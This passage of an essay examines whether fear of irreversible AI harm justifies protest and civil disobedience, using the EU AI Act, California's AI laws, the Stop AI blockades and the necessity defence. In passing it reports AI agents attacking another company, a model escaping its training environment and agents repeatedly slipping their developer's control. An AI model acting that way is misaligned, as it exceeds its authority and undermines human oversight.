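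Protesters need to know which of these problems they face, because a campaign for a new law will achieve little if the problem is that nobody enforces the existing one.

### The AI Act from proposal to amendment

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by use, banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placing heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. This approach suited systems built for one purpose, but not general-purpose models that can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus.

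National governments had begun to discuss this gap by late 2021. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they agreed on a position that covered general-purpose AI but left the details for later. The European Parliament added its own rules for general-purpose models in June 2023, and that autumn France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Companies must now document their general-purpose models. If they train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, they must normally also test it for serious risks and reduce them, guard the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

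The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have applied in stages since then, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose AI in August 2025, according to agentliability-eu, a website about the Act. The general-purpose rules took effect two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could not fine a company for breaking them until a year later.

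The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards for companies were not ready. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, reports that the Parliament and national ministers adopted the change in June 2026. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing, will now start on 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them. Duties for AI built into products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028.

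This postponement is weaker evidence of a dangerous delay than it looks. A biased hiring system can do serious and sometimes permanent harm to the people it rejects, but voters can still change the rules. The rules for general-purpose AI, which bear much more directly on the fear of losing control, kept their original dates. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause on regulation. The amendment also strengthened enforcement in one respect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it gives a larger role to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising the Act.

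Campaigners have a better complaint about the Act's exemption for most research and testing that companies do before they put a model on the market, because a loss of control could begin at that stage.

### California's narrower law

California could have regulated earlier. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required leading AI companies to have yearly outside audits and a way to shut their models down. Eight members of Congress had written to him that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

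Most of SB 53 applies only to companies with revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). These companies must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, which an analysis by the California State Assembly defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days.

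In July 2026, when SB 53 was less than a year old, OpenAI's agents broke into another company. An official from that office later told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public found out because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Legislators partly chose this gap between the technology and the law. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener listed major cyberattacks and loss of model control among the incidents that companies would have to report under an earlier version of the bill. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, later amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

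A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. Newsom's office responded that the state can update SB 53 as threats change. OpenAI's leaders also opposed SB 1047, but since the break-in they have called for a stronger SB 53. This history gives a protester more reason to complain that companies have too much influence over law, the basis of Smith's defence of disobedience, than that law is slow.

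### How fast AI is moving

METR measures AI progress partly by the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this length was doubling about every 4 to 4.5 months. The EU postponed its duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems by 16 months. If the trend held throughout the delay, the tasks AI could complete would become 12 to 16 times as long.

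*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the results of METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR estimated that a combined test score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under different assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research now accounts for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. It also concluded that growth in computing power does not explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this.

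Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then changed their dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If the first prediction is right, the EU's high-risk duties will begin in December of the year that such AI arrives.

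However, the group's record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, they said that their forecasts had hardly changed and that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses". Even the group's most aggressive forecast at that time gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration that they inferred from METR's report three months later. Their current methods give dates for the automated researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

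Automated research matters to the duty to wait because more dangerous systems might follow within months, too quickly for a parliament that needs two or three years to pass a law. Automated research would not by itself end anyone's choice.

### Correction time against risk

The longer lawful correction takes, the more likely an irreversible event is to happen first. If correction takes three years and the event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in each year, the chance of avoiding it for all three years is 0.97³, or 91.3 per cent. There is therefore an 8.7 per cent chance that the event happens before the correction.

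If protest brings the correction forward by one month, the chance of disaster over the remaining 35 months is 1 − 0.97^(35/12), or 8.5 per cent. That is 0.23 of a percentage point lower than it would be without the protest.

The 8.7 per cent chance that waiting fails helps determine how far the duty to wait is weakened. The quarter of a point helps determine whether a particular protest's benefits outweigh its harms. If the event is human extinction, that quarter of a point amounts to more than 18 million lives on average. This figure depends heavily on its inputs, all of which are uncertain.

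The three-year figure depends on what counts as correction. The EU's binding rules for general-purpose models came two years and eight months after ChatGPT, and fines came a year after the rules. The calculation also assumes that correction removes the whole danger. A European law cannot stop a laboratory that operates and sells its models elsewhere, and if the law removed only half the danger, the month would be worth half as much.

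Estimates of the risk differ widely, which the 3 per cent figure does not show. At Christiano's 10 per cent a year, continued for three years, the chance that the event comes first is 27 per cent, and shortening the wait by a month lowers it by 0.64 of a percentage point. A constant rate also leaves out changes in the risk over time, which matter because protest removes the last month of the wait. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first year, 3 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third, removing that month would lower the chance by about 1.4 points. The reduction would be very small if most of the risk came in the first year.

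The weakest assumption in this estimate is that a blockade would bring the law forward by a month. The research on climate protest found only suggestive evidence of any effect on policy. If a blockade had a one in a hundred chance of bringing the law forward by a month, it would reduce the probability of the event by about 1 in 43,000. Protest can also delay a law, and a month's delay would add about as much risk as a month's gain would remove. If a blockade is as likely to delay the law as to speed it up, its expected benefit is zero, no matter how bad the event would be.

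### Does slow law weaken the duty to wait?

Elected politicians voted for the EU's delay. People who wanted the high-risk duties to start in 2026 lost in the European Parliament and among national ministers, much as the opponents of the missiles lost in the Bundestag. Supporters of the 2026 date can hardly argue that the institutions were too slow to act, since they turned the Commission's proposal to postpone the duties into law in about eight months.

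A vote gives the delay democratic authority, but it does not entirely answer her argument. Step 3 of the reply concerns whether the harm may come before the correction, and a delay that a majority chose can be as dangerous as an unintended one. She would still need to show that the postponed duties could have prevented an irreversible outcome, which is difficult for rules about hiring and credit.

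The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nude images. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. Lawmakers could agree quickly because the harm was already happening, victims could describe it and hardly anyone wanted to defend the product. A future loss of control has none of these features. Slow lawmaking therefore partly reflects disagreement, and the duty to wait exists mainly for cases in which people disagree.

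Slow lawmaking also gives people time to notice what a draft has missed. The EU was able to add detailed rules for general-purpose models because it was still negotiating the Act when ChatGPT appeared. If it had finished within a year of the proposal, the law would have barely covered the systems that campaigners now fear most.

Governments can sometimes act without new legislation. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, writes that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. A campaigner who says the state cannot act in time has to explain why it could not intervene like this again. She could reply that a company can still use a model for research after it is taken off the market, and that a government may act this quickly for reasons unrelated to safety.

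Slow lawmaking weakens the duty to wait for legislation only when the danger is likely to arrive before new law takes effect and no faster lawful remedy is available. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is correct, the danger is urgent enough to take this possibility seriously. The history of the AI Act alone does not show that these conditions are met.

### What the pauses and plans buy

Companies can act faster than legislatures. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused training again after another model escaped from a restricted training environment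 on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The second pause ended on 1 October.

Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research meant to make future models more capable.

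In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Dario Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair measure of how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, but it could delay the danger by much less than six weeks because the company's researchers keep working.

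Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. At the 3 per cent yearly risk used in the earlier calculation, that amounts to about 0.02 of a percentage point of risk. Better protection of the weights may matter more than the delay itself.

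The 14-day wait does more if Anthropic keeps to it. Lifland expects it to delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei wrote in September that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, so these measures are far too small by his own standard.

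Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping is infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. His critics want to go further. Lifland thinks safety needs many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter than that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver should stop.

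In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that the world has no technical or political tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The United States and China have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it would not limit what anyone builds.

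Broader plans are at an early stage. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

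Both timetables leave plenty of time if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that society will take decades to adopt AI, but almost none if the AI Futures Project is right. A UN framework that met Guterres's deadline would arrive in November 2027, when AI might already have taken over AI research, and governments would still have to turn it into binding rules. The British plan could also delay a dedicated British law on AI, because Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

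## The blockades of OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2024 members of Stop AI, a small group from the San Francisco Bay Area, began blocking OpenAI's offices and the road outside. One of its organisers, Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail in August 2026. She was probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

### The chained doors and the protests that followed

A trial notice from Stop AI lists three blockades in 2024, on 12 September, 24 September and 21 October. A later blockade, on Saturday 22 February 2025, led to Kaufmyn's conviction. It took place at OpenAI's headquarters while the offices were closed. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that the protesters ran a steel chain through the handles of the front door, locked it and sat down in front of the door.

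OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, the officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. Kaufmyn and others refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

Kaufmyn had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) reports that she had also protested for decades against nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America. In June 2026 a jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of free speech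 concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students occupied the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. Police arrested 13 of them, ending the occupation after two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

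Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters that day and about four arrests. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, was in the crowd.

Other protests broke no law. In 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic to press its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to AI development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter stopped when his body began to fail, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a similar strike in late November 2026 and reached his tenth day on 2 December, according to Pho's *From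 hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026). TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender promised to stop if any one of his eight conditions was met. Hunger strikers do not need an exemption from the duty to wait, because they obey the law while trying to change people's minds.

### What the protesters wanted, and why

Stop AI wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, a demand its interim leader stated in KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025). Some of the people outside Anthropic wanted a narrower ban, on AI systems that design their own successors. The students in Washington objected mainly to job losses, water use and the political influence of technology companies, according to Khan's *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (2026).

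The argument from irreversible harm provides little support for the students, because a later government can tax the companies, limit their use of water and restrict their lobbying. Smith's defence of disobedience, which rests on unequal social power, applies much better to a sit-in at a lobbying office.

Stop AI's members appeal to irreversibility. In December 2025 Reichstadter wrote that nobody knew which day would be the last before the chance to end the race was "lost to us forever". This is close to the idea of foreclosure, though he did not connect it with elections or with what losing voters owe the winners. Kaufmyn told reporters that there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. In an interview from jail for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she warned of AI systems that would eventually take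 control, but she also listed surveillance, war, unemployment and suicides. Some of those harms are permanent for the people who suffer them, but voters could still change the policies that contribute to them.

More often the protesters say they are defending themselves. Before he locked the doors in February 2025, Reichstadter said he had a right to protect his own life and the lives of people he loved.

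When the protesters mention democracy, they usually mean that the public already agrees with them. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, written before the October 2024 blockade, an organiser cites a 2023 poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. The organiser writes that OpenAI and the government "disregard the will of the people". If so, the protesters are not a defeated minority, and the usual duty to wait hardly applies to them. But a poll is not a democratic decision, and the organiser admits that clicking an answer takes little commitment and that most Americans probably did not feel strongly yet.

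The word "permanent" also weakens any defense of Stop AI that appeals to future choice, because a permanent ban is meant to take the decision away from later voters. A pause until researchers can show that a system is safe would leave it with them. Supporters of the ban can reply that any country could leave a treaty, but a ban that countries can leave isn't really permanent, so they would do better not to call it that.

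Stop AI's press release and the organiser's comments on it disagree about what a blockade can do. The release claims that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. The organiser instead describes the blockade as a thorn in OpenAI's side that would draw public attention, after which many other communities would have to restrict the company's data, hardware and work. The release describes preventive direct action, while the organiser describes mostly agenda-setting protest, which is all that chaining a closed office on a Saturday could be.

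Reichstadter had used such methods before he campaigned against AI. In 2022 he spent two weeks on hunger strike over climate change and 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). He said then that civil resistance works. So his willingness to break the law does not depend on anything special about AI, although breaking it might still be easier to justify over AI than over climate change or abortion.

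### The necessity defence in California

Kaufmyn and her co-defendants did not deny blocking the doors. They planned to plead necessity, the legal defence that a crime was committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm with no lawful alternative. California's standard jury instructions divide it into six elements, and the defendant has to show that each is more likely true than not:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
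2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She actually believed that her acts were necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed this too.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

The defence suits sudden, local dangers. In 1998 a California appeal court held that a homeless man in Santa Ana should have been allowed to use it against a charge of sleeping outdoors, because he had evidence that the shelters were full that night.

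Kaufmyn could easily satisfy some elements. She did not build the technology, and she plainly believed in the danger, since she was ready to go to jail. The chain might have endangered anyone inside during a fire, but the office was closed and the police soon removed the chain.

The emergency is much harder to show. Even by Kaufmyn's own estimate, the harm was a year or more away, and courts usually require it to be much closer. Her best answer is that when the last chance to act comes matters more than when the harm does. Suppose a boat is drifting toward a waterfall an hour downstream, and the only landing place is a minute away. The passengers face an emergency now, though nobody will be hurt for an hour. If AI development has a similar last chance to prevent harm, the law should consider how soon that chance will pass. But Kaufmyn would then need evidence that it was close to passing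 in February 2025, and Reichstadter argued that nobody knows when it will pass.

The fifth element is also harder to satisfy than it looks, because it concerns the act as well as the danger. A juror could accept every warning about AI and still doubt that chaining this door was necessary to prevent the catastrophe. The Greenpeace volunteers had an easier defense after Lyng, because it required only an honest belief and because removing a crop does stop it from shedding pollen. American courts have also been reluctant to treat a lawful activity as an evil that trespassers may prevent, and developing AI is lawful.

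A judge can keep the defence from the jury if the evidence for any element of it is too weak. Before the trial, Kaufmyn did not know whether the judge would allow the defence. She guessed the trial would last ten days if he did and less if he did not.

It is unclear whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for the defence, and his views on AI would have had little bearing on the trespass itself. ynet reports that the jurors were not convinced that fear of AI justified breaking the law. Both suggest that the question came before the jury in some form. But a judge can admit such testimony and still decline to instruct the jury on the defence, and the District Attorney's announcement of the verdict does not mention necessity.

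If the jurors considered the necessity defense, they rejected at least one of its six elements, and nobody knows which. If they didn't consider it, they decided only that Kaufmyn had done what she admitted doing. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict sent a "resounding message" against protesters who endanger public safety. She probably read too much into it, as Lord Melchett did when he treated the Greenpeace acquittal as total vindication.

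### *United States v. Schoon*

In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the best-known American ruling on necessity and protest, a federal appeals court held that necessity can never excuse "indirect" civil disobedience, whatever evidence a defendant offers. Civil disobedience is indirect when protesters break a law that is not what they are protesting against. In December 1989, about 30 people had entered a federal tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest against American spending in El Salvador. They chanted, splashed fake blood on the counters and walls, and obstructed the office's work. The court upheld the convictions of several of them.

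The court gave three reasons. A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted cannot count as a harm in the required sense. A protest like this cannot stop the harm by itself, because someone else, such as Congress, still has to change course. Protesters can always petition Congress, which counts as a lawful alternative even if Congress is unlikely to agree.

*Schoon* interprets federal law, so it did not bind the state judge in Kaufmyn's case. The first reason also doesn't fit her protest well. She objected to a private company's actions, and although Congress had not forbidden companies from building superintelligence, it had never voted to allow it.

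The third reason is the legal form of the duty to wait, which can apply even when protesters fear irreversible harm. The protesters in Tucson feared such harm, since people were dying in El Salvador's civil war while they petitioned, but the court still told them to keep petitioning. This is consistent with limiting the reply to cases where people lose the ability to choose, because the deaths did not take away American voters' power to end the spending.

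If AI ended self-government, there would be no Congress left to petition, so the lawful alternative would not "always" exist. A defender of *Schoon* can answer that it existed on the day of the protest, which is the day that counts. This answer is convincing if Congress has time to act and declines. The protesters have then failed to persuade Congress, and the court was right that a small chance of success does not entitle them to break the law. The answer is not convincing if Congress could not act in time even with every member in agreement, because petitioning would then have no chance of working and so would not be an alternative.

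None of the court's three reasons would apply to a technician who discovers at midnight that an AI system is copying itself out of a laboratory, and who breaks into a locked room to cut the power. No legislature could help before morning, and the break-in itself would stop the copying.

The blockade of a closed office is very different. Congress could have acted in 2025, and the government did not need a new law when it briefly took Anthropic's models off the market in 2026. The second reason in *Schoon* is even harder to overcome, because an ineffective protest is no more necessary when the deadline is shorter. OpenAI's researchers could go back to work on Monday, and only OpenAI, its competitors or a government could stop them for longer.

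### Was it a last resort?

Courts can be too strict about alternatives, so an act that fails the legal test might still have been a moral last resort. But the timing of Stop AI's first blockades weakens the case that they were. California's legislature passed SB 1047, the bill requiring outside audits, in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Two of the three blockades in Stop AI's notice took place while Newsom was still deciding.

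If the bill was irrelevant to the group because audits are far from a ban, then the group had hardly begun to try lawful means, since no legislature had considered and rejected the ban it wanted.

By February 2025 the protesters had a better case. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and President Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety a month before the chaining. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, did not stop companies from developing superintelligence. A campaigner who expected disaster within a few years had good reason to think that the state and federal governments were both moving in the wrong direction.

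Even so, ordinary persuasion was far from exhausted. Connor Leahy is the US director of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers and wants governments to make creating superintelligence a crime. In August 2026 he told Democracy Now! that the main obstacle was a lack of awareness, because most people he met in Congress had not heard about the danger and were often very concerned once they had. Since many legislators had not yet heard the argument, Congress did not meet Rawls's condition that lawful appeals have shown the majority to be immovable or apathetic, even 18 months after the chaining.

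Kaufmyn has come to a similar view. After her conviction she said that Stop AI was turning from company executives to City Hall, since legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to persuade Rafael Mandelman, whom she had known for years and who was president of the board of supervisors, San Francisco's legislature. Cities can sometimes do more than it seems, as Cambridge's council did in 1976 when it used ordinary public health powers to halt some genetic research. It is unclear whether San Francisco could lawfully do the same to AI companies, and they could train their models elsewhere. But knowing Mandelman gives Kaufmyn a lawful route that most protesters lack, and she seems to have made it a priority only after the blockade.

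By the end of 2026 there were many more routes. California had sued OpenAI, alleging that it lost control of its agents at least 80 times and missed warnings before the agents attacked Hugging Face (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). The four campaign groups had separately sued five companies. Coxon's resignation had drawn wide attention to the risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause. Khan reports that more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers had called for international coordination to slow the most advanced AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ran in San Francisco in November's congressional elections.

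Most of this happened after Kaufmyn's protest, so it isn't a fair objection to her protest. But it is evidence against the claim that lawful means had run out by the time of the arrests at Anthropic.

Protesters can reply that none of these routes is fast enough. Courts may take years over the lawsuits, and Congress can ignore open letters. This argument supports a blockade only if breaking the law is faster. A blockade that works by alerting the public relies on the same legislatures and courts as a lawful march, so it can save time only by getting their attention sooner.

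### How much attention did the blockades get?

For a long time Stop AI's protests attracted little notice. About 20 members held a press conference on the steps of City Hall on the morning Kaufmyn first appeared for trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend. About 20 people also came when she announced her sentence. But in July 2026, hundreds marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Hunter (2026) documents in *Photos* for Mission Local.

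The legal proceedings brought the group more publicity than the chain did. In November 2025 a member of its defence team handed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, which made national news. A court cancelled the subpoena the next month. Kaufmyn's imprisonment then brought her coverage as far away as Israel. Democracy Now! opened with her voice from the county jail, then aired a long interview in which Leahy explained superintelligence and urged viewers to contact their lawmakers. This is how agenda-setting protest is supposed to work, although many of the programme's viewers probably already distrusted technology companies.

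The coverage also tended to state what the protesters feared. Reports on Kaufmyn usually explained that she thought AI could cause human extinction, partly because this made the story unusual, so the few readers Stop AI reached could learn its argument. By contrast, the British public knew Just Stop Oil well but mostly could not say what it wanted.

The defendants wanted the trial for the same reason. Stop AI said it would be the first time a jury of ordinary people was asked about the threat of extinction. Like the Cambridge review board's members, jurors have no stake in the dispute and hear from experts. But the board could spend four months on the question and recommend a policy, while Kaufmyn's jurors could only decide whether she was guilty.

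The protests are much harder to connect with anything officials did. California's lawsuit concerns the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, and Sanders cited recent incidents and the possible misuse of AI as his reasons for requesting a pause. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay while Callender was on hunger strike outside its offices, but the company said it wanted time to improve security and alignment. It had also just sold shares to the public, and more than a hundred people had protested about the sale on the day it took place. Nobody outside the company can say how much any of this influenced the decision.

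Most of the attention to AI risk in the second half of 2026 probably came from events that protesters did not arrange, such as the break-ins by AI agents, Coxon's resignation and Christiano's coin-flip warning. Coxon and Christiano were harder to dismiss than protesters because they had worked on the technology.

No one seems to have studied the AI blockades' effect on public opinion yet, the way Kenward and Brick studied Extinction Rebellion's. Such a study would now be difficult because Kaufmyn went to jail within a few weeks of the disclosures about the break-ins. Someone who became more worried about AI that August might have been responding to either event. Until researchers can separate the two, the blockades' effect is unknown, and it could be negative.

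### If the stakes are unlimited, what rules out violence?

If AI may soon kill everyone, it is hard to see why protesters should do no more than blockade a building. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average. Someone who compared only expected deaths would therefore conclude that they may kill one person to achieve that reduction.

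Stop AI has always rejected violence. The organiser who explained the 2024 blockade wrote that the group would not work with any activist whose plans were not peaceful. In November 2025 the group had to apply this rule to Sam Kirchner, a co-founder and one of Kaufmyn's co-defendants. He failed to appear in court on 21 November, and OpenAI locked down its offices the same day over threats that the authorities believed came from him. The next day Stop AI announced that he had assaulted another member and that it feared he might obtain a weapon to use against employees of AI companies. Kirchner said he was no longer part of the group. San Francisco police had warned that he might be violent, and he then disappeared. When Kaufmyn's trial began months later, nobody in Stop AI had seen him, and she used the livestream of her press conference to ask him to get in touch.

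In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas on suspicion of attacking Altman's home. According to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026), the suspect had a manifesto that warned of human extinction. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) describes how journalists then questioned groups that oppose AI.

Two cases cannot show that the argument from extinction makes people violent. Many people think AI could destroy humanity, and hardly any of them have hurt anyone. Pho finds that AI safety advocates are less willing to take drastic measures than their stated urgency would suggest. Stop AI's warning about its own co-founder also protected the people whose work the group wanted to end. But the restraint of people who make the argument does not answer the objection, which is about what the argument permits.

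Some of the protesters' own language makes the objection harder to answer. David Krueger, an AI researcher who has spoken at several of these protests, urged people to take nonviolent action, saying the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". But if someone really holds a gun to your head, the law of self-defence lets you use force, even deadly force. Anyone who relies on this comparison has to explain why it does not justify violence. One explanation is that self-defence permits force only against an immediate attack that the force would stop. An engineer walking to work is not attacking anyone, and hurting her would not stop the research. However, this explanation also removes most of the comparison's support for the blockade.

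A common practical objection to violence is that it would not work. Companies would replace the victims and tighten their security, and the public would turn against the cause, as Wasow's findings on the riots of 1968 suggest. This is very probably true, and it undermines the one-in-a-billion calculation, because nobody can tell whether an act of violence would lower the risk by that much or raise it. But the objection does not settle the question for anyone who thinks they have found an exception, as people who plan violence often do.

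Irreversibility gives protesters a better reason not to kill. They accuse AI companies of gambling with other people's lives in a way that nobody can correct if the companies are wrong, and killing someone to stop AI would be the same kind of gamble. If fears about AI turn out to be mistaken, the police can remove a blockade with bolt cutters and everyone can forgive it, but nothing can restore a life. Protesters who want to restrain companies because some mistakes can't be corrected have the same reason to restrain themselves. This reason is strongest for people who admit that they may be wrong. Stop AI did not do so in its 2024 press release, which put the chance of extinction above 99 per cent, and a reader warned the group that this made it easy to dismiss.

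Another reply is that protesters who break the law so that other people can go on deciding for themselves cannot consistently take decisions away from those people. On this view, the protest's purpose rules out coercion, however high the stakes.

An obvious objection to this reply is that coercing a few people now might preserve the choices of billions later, and so protect more choice than it takes away. This objection can be answered only if each protester must respect other people's choices, rather than increase the total amount of choice by any available means. People who rely purely on weighing one harm against another cannot give that answer. It suits people who say they are defending democracy, since a democrat who silences one opponent to save the votes of two others has misunderstood why votes matter.

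Militant democracy allows coercion to protect future choice, but it leaves the decision to a court, while private citizens who use force make that decision themselves.

Taken literally, the reply would rule out the blockade as well. Chaining a door is coercive because it keeps out people with a legal right to enter. The ban that Stop AI wants would also be coercive, as all laws are. A rule against all coercion is therefore too strict, and the reply needs a narrower rule against taking away other people's power to decide the matter.

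By that standard, the February 2025 chain blockade of OpenAI was acceptable. It kept nobody from making decisions about AI, and legislators and voters had the same options afterward as before. OpenAI was able to call the police and did, and the protesters waited for their citations. The blockade was therefore consistent with its purpose, but it was still trespass and needed a justification. It may not have had one, because the case that it was a last resort was weak.

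The plan behind it is harder to defend. The organiser wrote in 2024 that if the group won with a necessity defence, it would gain the legal freedom to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances until the company stopped causing harm. An acquittal would not have given it that freedom, because one jury's verdict does not bind the next. But if a few hundred activists had blocked enough doors for long enough, they would have decided for the public whether the country develops advanced AI, even without hurting anyone.
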